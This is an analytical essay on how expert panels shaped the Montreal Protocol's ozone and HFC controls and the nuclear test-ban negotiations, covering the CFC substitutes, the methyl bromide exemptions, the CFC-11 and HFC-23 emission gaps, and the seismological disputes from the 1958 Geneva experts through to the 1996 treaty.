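Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the technology panel did more than the other two panels to drive the later cuts, because industry engineers served on it and helped find and spread substitutes.

Governments could not judge whether a factory could clean circuit boards without CFC-113, and the firms that could judge had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. On a committee, an engineer who said that nothing else worked had to convince engineers from other firms, some of whom might already have switched. Members also took home what they learned from each other, so the committees were reducing the cost of a phase-out while estimating it. Once the parties tightened the schedule, the market for substitutes grew, and firms had more reason to send good engineers to the next round.

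If this is right, the panel changed what governments wanted by making cuts cheaper, which is consistent with the interest-based view. The size of the panel's network also fits the argument. For the 1998 assessment, it drew on 230 experts from 46 countries, while the science panel drew on 304 from 35.

The sociologist Brian Gareau accepts much of this account but draws a more critical lesson from it. In *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010), he writes that industry paid for almost all of the early search for alternatives and held most of the seats on the expert panels that dealt with CFCs. He adds that the largest CFC producers then gained the most from selling the substitutes. He argues that the chemical industry did not accept the protocol until it had profitable alternatives in development and its own scientists were convinced of the damage. Even so, engineers without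 a commercial interest in the substitutes might have been less helpful on the panels.

The substitutes also caused a climate problem later. The technology experts recorded it as progress when refrigerators and car air conditioners first used HFC-134a. It was progress for the ozone layer, because hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase them down. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), an Ozone Secretariat briefing for the amendment's tenth anniversary, reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

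### What the technology panel may not do

The panel may present information relevant to policy, but it may not evaluate policy issues, recommend a policy, or judge the merit or success of any country's plans, strategies or regulations. These limits are in the terms of reference that the parties approved in 2012, reprinted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*. The earlier terms, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, contained the same prohibitions, but in 2012 the parties added that the panel presents recommendations "when specifically requested", as it had already done for years on exemptions.

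Members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or companies. Since 2012 they cannot be current representatives of a party. Reports require consensus and must reflect minority views. The panel's specialist committees write most of the detailed material. The panel can attach comments to a committee's report but cannot change its substance.

The parties want about half of the technology experts to come from developing countries. In 2026, nine of the panel's 19 did, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The share at the science panel's review meeting is far below half. Developing countries seem to have insisted on balance among the experts who estimate costs and feasibility, but tolerated imbalance among atmospheric chemists.

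### Methyl bromide

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil to kill pests before planting, and US strawberry and tomato growers relied on it heavily. In 1995 and 1997 the parties agreed to phase it out, with a 2005 deadline for developed countries. By then the panels were reporting that alternatives existed for every use except treating goods for quarantine and before shipping. The treaty, assessment cycle and panel structure were the same as for CFCs. The main difference was that neither the producers of methyl bromide nor the growers expected to gain from a ban.

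The protocol lets the parties exempt some uses from a phase-out, on the panel's advice. For CFCs, a use had to be essential for health, safety or the functioning of society, as with asthma inhalers. For methyl bromide, the parties agreed in 1997 on a looser "critical use" test, which, according to Gareau, depends on market conditions for the individual user. Suppose a strawberry grower could use another fumigant that kills nearly as many pests but cuts the farm's profit by a third. The grower would fail the first test, because society does not need cheap strawberries to function. Under the second, the experts have to decide how much lost profit makes an alternative unfeasible, which they cannot determine from chemistry.

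A country that wants an exemption nominates an amount, the methyl bromide committee recommends how much is justified, and the parties decide. The United States pushed hard for exemptions and in 2003 threatened to leave the treaty. It kept using the chemical well beyond 2005. Gareau says the experts disagreed about alternatives because some had connections to the methyl bromide industry. The dispute therefore continued within the committee, so governments were not simply overruling a united panel.

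Methyl bromide also has natural sources, and oceans and soils remove some of it. Between 1994 and 1998 the science panel lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential from 0.6 to 0.4, so 10,000 tonnes of it was now estimated to do as much damage as 4,000 tonnes of CFC-11, rather than 6,000. Growers could fairly say that the harm was smaller than governments had believed when they agreed to the phase-out. But it was still large enough to matter, and the lower estimate did not affect whether other fumigants worked.

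The parties responded by changing the rules for experts. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on establishment and organisation of assessment panels* lists two reviews of the methyl bromide committee's working procedures, from a special meeting in 2004 and the regular meeting later that year. The parties singled out no other committee in this way. Guidelines on disclosing interests followed in 2006, and full conflict-of-interest rules in 2012. Methyl bromide was probably not the only reason for the 2012 rules, since the decision also cites new conflict-of-interest procedures at the IPCC and under another chemicals treaty.

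Under the 2012 rules, a conflict of interest is a current interest of a member, or of the member's partner or dependant, that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives somebody an unfair advantage. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict. Members must disclose their interests every year and report any change within 30 days. They can withhold commercial secrets, but must then stay out of all discussion of the subject. If talks fail to settle a case, the panel can exclude a member from a defined area of work by a three-quarters majority.

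Experts employed by industry can also serve. The medical and chemicals committee in 2026 included employees of AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline and the chemical company Chemours. In 2025 two manufacturers, Danfoss and Midea, hosted meetings of the refrigeration committee free of charge. If Parson is right, banning such people would remove the knowledge that made the panel useful. The parties chose to manage the risk instead, but their rules are better suited to catching an individual with a financial stake in a product than a committee where most members share an industry's outlook.

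### CFC-11 and the limits of self-reporting

Every party reports its own production and consumption. Scientists can check these reports independently by measuring the atmosphere, because they know roughly how fast each gas breaks down. If breakdown removes 20 units of a gas in a year but the amount in the air falls by only 12, someone must have released 8 units, whatever governments reported.

This is how scientists caught the largest known breach of the protocol. Developing countries were supposed to have stopped making CFCs by 2010, ten years after the deadline set in London for developed countries. In 2018 scientists reported large and unexpected emissions of CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that works undercover, found that makers of polyurethane foam in China were using it illegally. According to EIA (2021), the amount in the air was falling again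 as expected three years later, but the size of the emissions and the quantity still trapped in foam remained unknown.

CFC-11 was already illegal, so the parties did not need a new cut. They asked the science and technology panels to explain where the emissions had come from. Then, in each year from 2021 to 2025, they adopted a decision on improving the monitoring network, which has few stations in much of the world. At Kigali in November 2026 they could not agree on how new stations would operate in their host countries, and the meeting ended without a decision. The subjects under discussion included finance, data sharing and liability, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

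Enforcement in China probably stopped most of the illegal production. Scientists and campaigners had real influence because they made the breach impossible to deny, but the panels became involved only afterwards.

### HFC-23 and the replenishment of the fund

The parties are now dealing with a similar gap over HFC-23, one of the most potent greenhouse gases under the protocol. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, which is a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. Factories can destroy the HFC-23 instead of venting it. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) compares what governments report with what scientists find in the air.

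| HFC-23 in 2024 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Generated by factories making HCFCs and HFCs, as reported | 23,809 |
| Emitted by those factories, as reported | 1,003 |
| Emitted from all known sources, including TEAP's estimates | 1,500 to 3,500 |
| Emitted worldwide, calculated from air measurements | 13,000 to 15,000 |

The last two ranges are at least 9,500 tonnes apart, about 40 per cent of all the HFC-23 that the factories reported generating. Either some factories release gas that they say they destroy, or they generate much more than they report, or there is a large source that nobody has found. The science panel has concluded that errors in the air measurements cannot account for the gap.

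The parties have asked the technology panel about HFC-23 emissions every year since 2022, but governments contributed little to the answers. TEAP (2025) told the parties in Nairobi that only China, the European Union, India, Japan and the United States had submitted information for the 2025 report. The latest decision, in November 2026, encourages countries to voluntarily share emission estimates from air measurements and asks the science panel for more analysis.

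The panel's 2026 report describes how China, the European Union, India and the United States measure and regulate emissions, but the panel's terms of reference bar it from judging whether any of these systems is working. This restriction protects the panel from governments that would resent criticism. It also prevents the experts who know most about the factories from naming a country whose rules seem to be failing.

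The panel has had a similar experience with money. Every three years, at the parties' request, it estimates how much the protocol's Multilateral Fund needs to help developing countries comply. For 2027 to 2029 it estimated $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, little more than half of the lower figure, and $335 million of that was left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat considers the package adequate, and the unspent money suggests that some projects have moved slowly.

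In the early 1990s the panels' findings led quickly to binding cuts because governments could act on them by accepting a lower limit or an earlier date, which the Protocol's adjustment procedure was designed to allow. The Protocol has no equivalent procedure for inspecting factories, paying for monitoring stations or filling the fund. When a finding has called for one of these, the parties have usually requested another report or agreed to less than the finding implied. Methyl bromide is a partial exception, since the parties agreed a phase-out date but also allowed exemptions that depended on individual farmers' profits.

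Another reason to be careful about treating the Montreal Protocol panels as a model is that they have always worked for governments that had already accepted that the problem was real and promised to act on it. Their record is good evidence that experts can help such governments do more, sooner and at lower cost. It is much weaker evidence about whether a panel can persuade a government that has made no promise, because these panels have never had to try.

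### The 2026 assessment and a cheaper work cycle

The treaty sets a deadline for the ozone panels, whereas the IPCC's member governments can argue over its timetable. In the current round, the science panel has already released its executive summary, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The assessment covers proposals to cool the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere, which could affect the ozone layer. The parties will consider the three panels' reports in 2027.

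Governments have meanwhile been looking for savings. In July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat set out options that included meeting every two years instead of every year, with the panels reporting progress every four years instead of annually. The four-yearly assessment would stay, with the next still due in 2030. In November the parties agreed to smaller changes. They will try a four-day working group meeting in 2027 instead of a five-day one, and the technology panel will present its progress report online. The methyl bromide and foams committees will normally report every two years. That is reasonable for methyl bromide, because the committee now reviews exemptions only when a country nominates one.

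The savings are small, since panel meetings and travel took up about 6 per cent of the treaty's main trust fund in 2025. The panels face a bigger threat from outside the treaty. Two of the science panel's four co-chairs work for American agencies, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which also do much of the world's atmospheric monitoring. At a working group meeting in July 2025, an environmental group warned of staff and budget cuts at both agencies, and several parties objected to relying on "just one country" for the work, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on the talks. If those measurements stopped, the panels could still deliver their reports on time, but they would be much less likely to notice another unexpected rise in emissions like that of CFC-11.

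## The 1958 test-ban experts and the agreement that new data undid

Unlike the ozone panels, which have always advised governments that had promised to act, the scientists who met to discuss nuclear testing in 1958 advised governments that had not agreed on the purpose of the meeting. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man, and by 1957 both superpowers were discussing a halt to tests. The Soviet Union wanted to ban tests first and arrange controls afterwards, but the United States wanted controls first because it feared that the Soviet Union, as a closed society, could keep testing in secret.

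President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts should first work out how to police a ban. He wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in April 1958 that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviet side took this to mean that a treaty would follow. The Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

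### Seven weeks in Geneva

The Conference of Experts opened on 1 July 1958. A single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the State Department sent only junior observers. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), which drew on interviews with most of the American scientists who took part, found that nobody had told them how much risk of undetected cheating the United States would accept.

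The experts had little trouble with explosions in the air or the ocean, which give off sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion may give off nothing detectable at a distance except seismic waves, and the experts had records of only one such test. This was Rainier, which the United States had set off in Nevada in September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15.)

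To tell explosions from earthquakes, the Western scientists relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An earthquake moves it downwards first at some stations, and an explosion does not. They wanted a clear record of this first movement at five stations. The number of stations the network needed therefore depended on the smallest explosion that governments wanted to identify, which was a political choice.

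| Proposal | Control posts | Underground events the Western scientists expected it to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | 90% at 20 kilotons, 50% at 5, 5% at 1 |
| American | About 650 | 90% at 1 kiloton |
| British | 160 to 170 on land, plus about 10 ships | 90% at 5 kilotons, few at 1 |

James Fisk, who led the Western team, suggested a report that would describe all three systems and their limits. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, would accept only a report that recommended one. Fisk asked Washington whether the risk of the British system was acceptable to the United States but could not get an answer, and on 11 August the two sides agreed on the British system without one.

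Even the British system would leave between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that looked like explosions of about 5 kilotons. The experts agreed that an international body could send inspectors to the sites of these events. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported at the time that a team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles. The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted one after every suspicious event, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

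In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, Scoville counted three political concessions by the Soviet side, which accepted foreign observers on air-sampling flights, 15 to 20 control posts on its territory, and the principle of inspection. Many of the Americans had arrived suspecting that Moscow planned to test in secret while the West stopped. Every Western delegate who discussed this with Scoville had changed his mind by the end, partly because the Soviet experts had pressed for a system that could detect 1-kiloton explosions.

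The conference ended on 21 August. The next day Eisenhower proposed opening political talks on 31 October, and offered to stop testing for a year once they began. The State Department had wanted to take the lead, but the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, thought that a test ban on its own would endanger American security. The United States had said for years that the obstacle was a lack of agreement on controls, so it could hardly ignore such an agreement once the experts had reached one. This is good evidence that the experts moved the American government at least to negotiate.

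All three nuclear powers tested heavily before the talks opened. Some of the American tests undid the experts' agreement.

### From yield to magnitude

Seismologists measure the ground's movement at several stations, correct each reading for distance and average the results to get a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of one unit means ten times as much movement. For typical underground explosions at the Nevada Test Site, Richards and Zavales cite this formula from 1981, in which *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

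*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

The logarithms of 1, 5 and 20 are 0, 0.70 and 1.30, so explosions of those yields have magnitudes of 3.92, 4.49 and 4.97. Multiplying the yield by 20 raises the magnitude by only about one unit.

The numbers in the formula depend on the rock. For the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, a 1992 formula gives the magnitude as 4.45 plus 0.75 times the logarithm of the yield in kilotons. A 5-kiloton explosion there has a magnitude of 4.97, the same as a 20-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Nobody could have known this in 1958, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear weapon underground.

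Small errors in magnitude matter because earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. The experts had worked with a magnitude of 4.25 for Rainier, give or take 0.4. An error of 0.4 would multiply or divide the number of comparable earthquakes by 2.5.

### The October tests

In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions in Nevada. The two most useful to seismologists had yields of 5 and about 20 kilotons. The strongest signals were only about 60 per cent of what was expected after Rainier, according to a paper by Eisenhower's science advisers in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, the record of a meeting on 30 December. The first movement was also harder to see. Government seismologists concluded that what the experts had claimed for 5 kilotons applied "more nearly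 to about 20 KT".

Fisk told the meeting that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, but that further tests might raise or lower the estimates. American diplomats took the data to the Soviet delegation in Geneva on 5 January 1959.

Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that the Geneva system could not tell between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year from 5-kiloton explosions, up from an earlier estimate of 20 to 100. The weaker signals explain only a small part of this increase. A drop to 60 per cent of the expected signal strength lowers the magnitude by about 0.2, which would less than double the number of comparable earthquakes. Seismologists also trusted first movements less, and Romney assumed that the world had about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more. Richards and Zavales put the number at about 7,500.

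The Soviet delegation refused for months to discuss the data. Its reasons were partly tactical, but the Americans had asked for an agreed scientific basis and were now reopening it. The 1958 experts had produced a single set of numbers, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol expect the numbers to change with each assessment. The Western draft treaty of 1961 still defined the control system by reference to the experts' report, and changing those specifications would have required the consent of all three nuclear powers. The Western draft of August 1962 let an international commission set the technical standards by majority vote, a better design that came more than three years after the dispute began.

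### The Berkner panel and the muffling theory

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* quotes the panel's brief, which was to look for ways to make the Geneva system more capable without adding manned posts.

In March 1959 the panel recommended putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10. The signal from an earthquake or explosion reaches all the instruments in much the same form, while background tremors differ from one to the next and partly cancel out when seismologists add the records together. The improvement grows with the square root of the number of instruments, so ten times as many make the signal about three times clearer. The panel also proposed small unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, which it thought could identify 98 per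 cent of 1-kiloton events.

The panel's proposals might have restored the original capability, but they required far more equipment on Soviet soil. A new theory also suggested that tests would be easier to hide. Albert Latter, a physicist at the research institute RAND, calculated that setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity would make its signal as much as 300 times weaker. The Berkner panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. Either reduction was a problem for a system that had trouble at 5 kilotons even without concealment. Soviet negotiators asked why a government that wanted a treaty would spend its time working out how to evade one.

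Eisenhower wanted a treaty but had to account for both findings, so in April 1959 he proposed banning only tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, which existing methods could monitor. Khrushchev refused because the United States would go on testing underground and in space.

### Two readings of the same explosions

Soviet diplomats eventually agreed to another technical meeting, which began in Geneva in November 1959. The historian Barth studied its verbatim records in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. The Soviet scientists first objected that the Americans had not used the seismograph specified in 1958. Fisk answered that no existing instrument met that specification.

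The dispute over the measurements was more serious. Seismic waves from an explosion are weak between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away, because a layer deep in the earth bends them aside. The Soviet seismologist Yuri Riznichenko wanted to leave out readings from this "shadow zone" and from two low-reading stations in California, while the Americans wanted to average all the readings. For the larger October test, the Soviet method gave a magnitude of 5.1 and the American method 4.8. The American statistician John Tukey said that anyone who followed the Soviet procedure "would be looked at in a very peculiar way" by colleagues. Richards and Zavales take the Soviet criticism more seriously, noting that fewer than thirty stations were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

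Each side fitted its own formula to the data. In this table, the two later formulas give some idea of who was right.

| Formula | 1 kiloton | 5 kilotons | 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scientists, 1959: 3.65 + log *Y* | 3.65 | 4.35 | 4.95 |
| Soviet scientists, 1959: 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* | 4.20 | 4.67 | 5.07 |
| Nevada, 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | 3.92 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| Soviet site, 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 4.45 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

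The Nevada figures lie almost exactly halfway between the two fits. Both sides therefore seem to have been wrong about Nevada by similar amounts, though the comparison is rough because in 1959 they also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use. Both also underestimated how strong the signals would be at the Soviet site.

The American scientists said that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists first said 7,400 and finally 3,000. The difference between the two formulas at 1 kiloton would make the American number about 3.5 times as large as the Soviet one, which fits the first Soviet figure. To reach 3,000, the Soviet scientists needed some further assumption that lowered the count.

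The meeting ended in December without a joint conclusion. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. The records contain no sign that either government had told its scientists to distort the evidence. Each group chose, from among defensible methods, the ones that suited its government.

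### Counting inspections

Although experts could not say how many events were suspicious, politicians could still bargain over how many to inspect. In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban underground explosions only above magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. It also asked for about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March Moscow accepted the threshold on condition that smaller tests also stop while scientists worked on detecting them, but its plan contained no inspection quota.

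Neither side knew that the proposed treaty would have restricted the Soviet Union more than the United States. By later formulas, a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the Soviet site.

By 1961 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year, while the United States wanted 20. That September the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed within weeks, and in March 1962 it dropped the threshold. An American research programme called Vela had found that the Soviet Union had far fewer shallow earthquakes than Americans had assumed. In 1962 American officials estimated that a full ban would leave 50 to 75 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, about two-fifths of the earlier figure. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, they lowered their demand to between eight and ten inspections, while Khrushchev offered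 two or three.

Whether that gap mattered depends on how many secret tests a cheater would need. Suppose there are 60 unidentified events in a year, five of them secret explosions, and inspectors choose sites at random. With ten inspections, they have about a 60 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the explosions. With three, the chance is 23 per cent. Real inspectors would have a better chance of picking the right place, since they would start with the most suspicious events, but they might not be able to prove anything there, because an explosion may leave its debris deep underground. The difference was big enough for reasonable officials to care about, but hardly enough to make one treaty safe and the other reckless.

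### The treaty that left the question out

In August 1962 the United States and Britain had also drafted a treaty that allowed underground tests and needed no international controls. Moscow rejected it, but on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and no longer insisted on a pause in underground testing.

The American negotiators in Moscow tried once more for a full ban. They had brought one seismologist, Frank Press, but their hosts claimed that the Soviet seismologists were all away or unavailable. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished a partial treaty within ten days. It bans tests everywhere except underground, and forbids underground tests if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It does not mention inspections, control posts or seismic magnitude, because each country could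 watch the air, the oceans and space for itself.

The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had asked for an extensive programme of underground tests as one condition of their support. Fallout declined sharply, but over the next three decades five countries, later joined by India, carried out more than 1,500 underground explosions.

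### Was the uncertainty the obstacle?

One reading of the 1963 partial ban is that scientists did not know enough to police a full ban, so governments responsibly settled for the part they could check. The other is that people who wanted to keep testing used the uncertainty to block a full ban they would have opposed anyway.

The physicist Hans Bethe's conduct is the best evidence that the experts' uncertainty was honest. Bethe supported a test ban and told the 1958 conference that nobody could muffle an explosion significantly. A year later, he joined Latter, who opposed a ban, in arguing that the muffling theory was correct. If Bethe had been bending the evidence to suit his policy views, he would have argued against the theory.

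The American Gnome test of December 1961 also showed how limited seismologists' knowledge was. The 3-kiloton explosion produced stronger signals than the 5-kiloton test of 1958, which helped the case for a ban. But seismologists calculated from the signals that it was about 130 kilometres deep, when its true depth was about 350 metres. Under a treaty, they would have classified it as an earthquake.

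Compared with later findings, Romney's testimony overstated the number of earthquakes and understated both what a global network could detect and the signal from an explosion of a given size. All three errors made a ban look harder to police. By the early 1970s seismologists thought that the Soviet Union and China together had almost no earthquakes a year that they could not tell from a 5-kiloton explosion, whereas Romney had estimated 100 to 500. Military caution could explain these errors as well as bias could, since an Air Force analyst would get more blame for missing a Soviet test than for mistaking an earthquake for one.

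The experts had also relied on the wrong evidence. Almost all the argument up to 1963 concerned the first movement of the fastest wave. In June 1963, weeks before the treaty, researchers reported that most of the earthquakes they studied had sent out surface waves 5 to 10 times stronger than those from any comparable explosion. This comparison, which seismologists later refined, distinguishes earthquakes from explosions much better than the first movement does. The network designed in 1958 was never built, but it would have worked down to magnitude 3 rather than 4, according to Console (2025) in *The GSE Story*, a history of the standing group of seismologists that governments set up in 1976.

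There is also direct evidence that some officials had other motives. Jacobson and Stein write that opponents of a ban inside the American government found demands for an enormous control organisation a convenient way to work against it without attacking it openly. In December 1958, before the muffling theory reached the negotiators, the Atomic Energy Commission proposed banning only atmospheric tests and leaving underground tests for later. Its stated reason was the difficulty of detection, but it had also opposed a separate test ban on security grounds before anyone had the October data.

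Later events are harder to reconcile with the first reading. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted, but governments did not agree on a full ban until 1996. If detection had been the only obstacle, a treaty should have followed much sooner. But Washington might by then have wanted a stricter standard, and the delay does not prove that better seismology would have failed to secure a full ban in 1963, when both leaders seem to have wanted one.

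Eisenhower and Kennedy probably did worry about detection. Their demand for inspections fell by about half as the estimated number of suspicious events fell, as one would expect if they took the evidence seriously. The weapons laboratories and the armed forces had reasons to keep testing that better detection would not remove. Uncertainty about detection gave them arguments that could persuade senators who did not share those reasons. Richards and Zavales doubt that enough senators would have backed a full ban even if Khrushchev and Kennedy had agreed on the number of inspections.

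Internal papers from 1961 and 1962 could separate the two groups. Officials who opposed a ban because of poor detection should have softened when the Vela results came in. Those who responded by raising a different objection were probably using the uncertainty as an excuse. Researchers would also need to know whether Khrushchev could have accepted more than three inspections under any conditions. Jacobson and Stein thought that American policy had never been flexible enough to find out. If he could not have, both American readings exaggerate the importance of seismology, because no American estimate of the number of suspicious earthquakes would have produced a full ban.

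## Seismologists and the test ban from 1976 to today

After the 1963 treaty, seismologists had no network to build and no deadline to meet. Experts still met occasionally in Geneva, where each delegation presented papers from its own institutes. After one of these meetings, in July 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers from Sweden's defence research establishment, decided that they would never lead to anything concrete. According to Console, the two wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments and a consistent agenda. Sweden proposed one in spring 1976, and on 22 July the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

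### What the group could decide

The conference asked the group to specify a monitoring system with a worldwide network of existing and planned seismic stations, links to carry their data, and centres that would locate and identify events and circulate the results. It did not ask whether this system would be good enough to police a ban, so the group could work for years without an answer to that question. In 1958 the American scientists had needed an answer and could not get one from Washington.

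Governments chose the members. Experts from 27 countries took part in the early sessions. The Soviet Union and Britain missed the first, in August 1976, and Romania was the only Warsaw Pact country to attend it. The leadership was unusually stable. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until he died in 1982, Dahlman chaired it from 1983, and Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary for all twenty years. Between sessions, national institutes did most of the work at their own expense.

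### Three worldwide trials

A seismic station typically picks up ten or more events a day. The group wanted each station to promptly report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time, strength and main frequency. A data centre could then locate an event from the times its waves reached different stations. A full recording of the ground's movement contains far more data, so in the original design a station sent one only when somebody asked about a particular event.

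Exchanging only measurements suited the telex lines of the 1970s, but other countries had to trust the analyst who had read them off the seismogram. In August 1986, ten years after the group was formed and a year after Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the recordings as well.

| Trial | What stations sent | Where scientists analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly measurements, over the world weather service's telex network | Experimental data centres |
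| 1991 | Measurements and recordings, over high-speed links | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995 to 2000 | Recordings in real time, at first from seismic stations only | One prototype centre in Arlington |

The 1984 trial tested whether countries could pool measurements every day. The 1991 trial added the recordings, about 3.1 megabytes a day, compared with about 36 gigabytes a day from the treaty's network now. Four centres working on the same data could produce four different lists of events, and for the third trial the group replaced them with a single centre in Arlington. The 1994 plan called for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. Eventually more than 50 countries took part, and the centre used data from over 200 facilities, including some that listened for sound in the air and the ocean or sampled the air for radioactivity. In five years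 it listed 99,212 events, about 53 a day.

The trials relied mainly on natural earthquakes, so they were a good test of whether the system could detect and locate events but a weaker test of whether it could tell an explosion from an earthquake.

Some of the most useful technical progress came from outside the group. In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for a very large array of seismometers in Norway, 110 kilometres across, to record Soviet tests. When it cut the funding in 1976, Norwegian and American scientists designed a much smaller array that picked up high-frequency waves from events up to 3,000 kilometres away. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna call this array a "game changer" in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, their history of the Norwegian institute that ran both arrays. The small array opened in 1985, and 84 participants in the disarmament conference, from 41 countries, came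 to see it working.

### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

While the group was designing its network, seismologists in the United States were arguing with their own government about Soviet tests. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither had ratified it, but both said they would respect the limit from 1976. American analysts estimated the yields of Soviet tests from their magnitudes, and some of the largest appeared to be well over the limit. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that the treaty was "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating" in the Senate.

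The estimates were too high because the rock deep beneath the American and Soviet test sites differs. American scientists had learned how magnitude relates to yield mostly from their own tests in Nevada. The upper mantle there is hot, and hot rock absorbs part of the waves that seismologists use to measure magnitude. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies above older, colder rock that lets more of the signal through.

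According to the formulas that Richards and Zavales cite, an explosion of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 5.7 at the Nevada site and 6.1 at the Kazakh site. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Kazakh explosion would put its yield at about 470 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be about three times the limit. Officials allowed for some difference between the sites, but many seismologists thought they allowed too little. If officials had corrected for only half the difference, they would still have estimated the same test at about 260 kilotons.

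In 1982 the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued in *Scientific American* that the reports of cheating came from a badly calibrated formula. Four years later the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. In 1987 the administration nevertheless repeated the finding of a likely violation. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

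Officials could reasonably have doubted the seismologists in the early 1980s, because nobody outside the Soviet Union had independently measured the yield of a large test in Kazakhstan. It is harder to explain why they kept accusing the Soviet Union of cheating after their own intelligence agency had revised its estimates, though the accusation supported the administration's demand for more intrusive checks on Soviet tests.

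The two governments then each measured an explosion at the other's site. In September 1988 American scientists in Kazakhstan put a cable in the ground next to a Soviet device and timed how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, a method that does not depend on the deep rock. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the Senate approved the 1974 treaty that September with no votes against. The seismologists had been right about the rock for years, but the treaty advanced only after Soviet leaders had let Americans onto the site.

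### From the group's design to the 1996 treaty

The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States in 1992. Negotiations on a full ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. In the foreword to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the talks, Patricia Lewis says the disarmament conference had "prepared the ground" by setting up the Group of Scientific Experts.

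The treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send it on request. The total of 170 is almost exactly what the 1958 experts had recommended, but these stations do not need foreign staff on site. Three other networks monitor sound in the ocean, low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. Including the laboratories that analyse the air samples, the system has 337 facilities. A data centre in Vienna took over the software from Arlington, and many members of the group went on to work for the treaty's organisation or to represent their governments there, as Haas would expect of an epistemic community.

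The treaty also keeps the separation that the group's mandate made in 1976. The data centre supplies data and analysis, but member states decide for themselves whether somebody has broken the ban. Ringdal and colleagues contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose own staff assess whether states comply with their safeguards obligations.

Negotiators found it harder to agree on who could order an on-site inspection, a question the 1958 experts had left unsettled. Under the 1996 treaty, 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must vote for one, a number the negotiators settled on only in the last weeks of the talks.

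### Did twenty years of preparation matter?

Ringdal and colleagues say the negotiators exploited "a window of political opportunity" and drew heavily on the group's results. Two of the three researchers served on the group, so they are well placed to know but also have a stake in its reputation.

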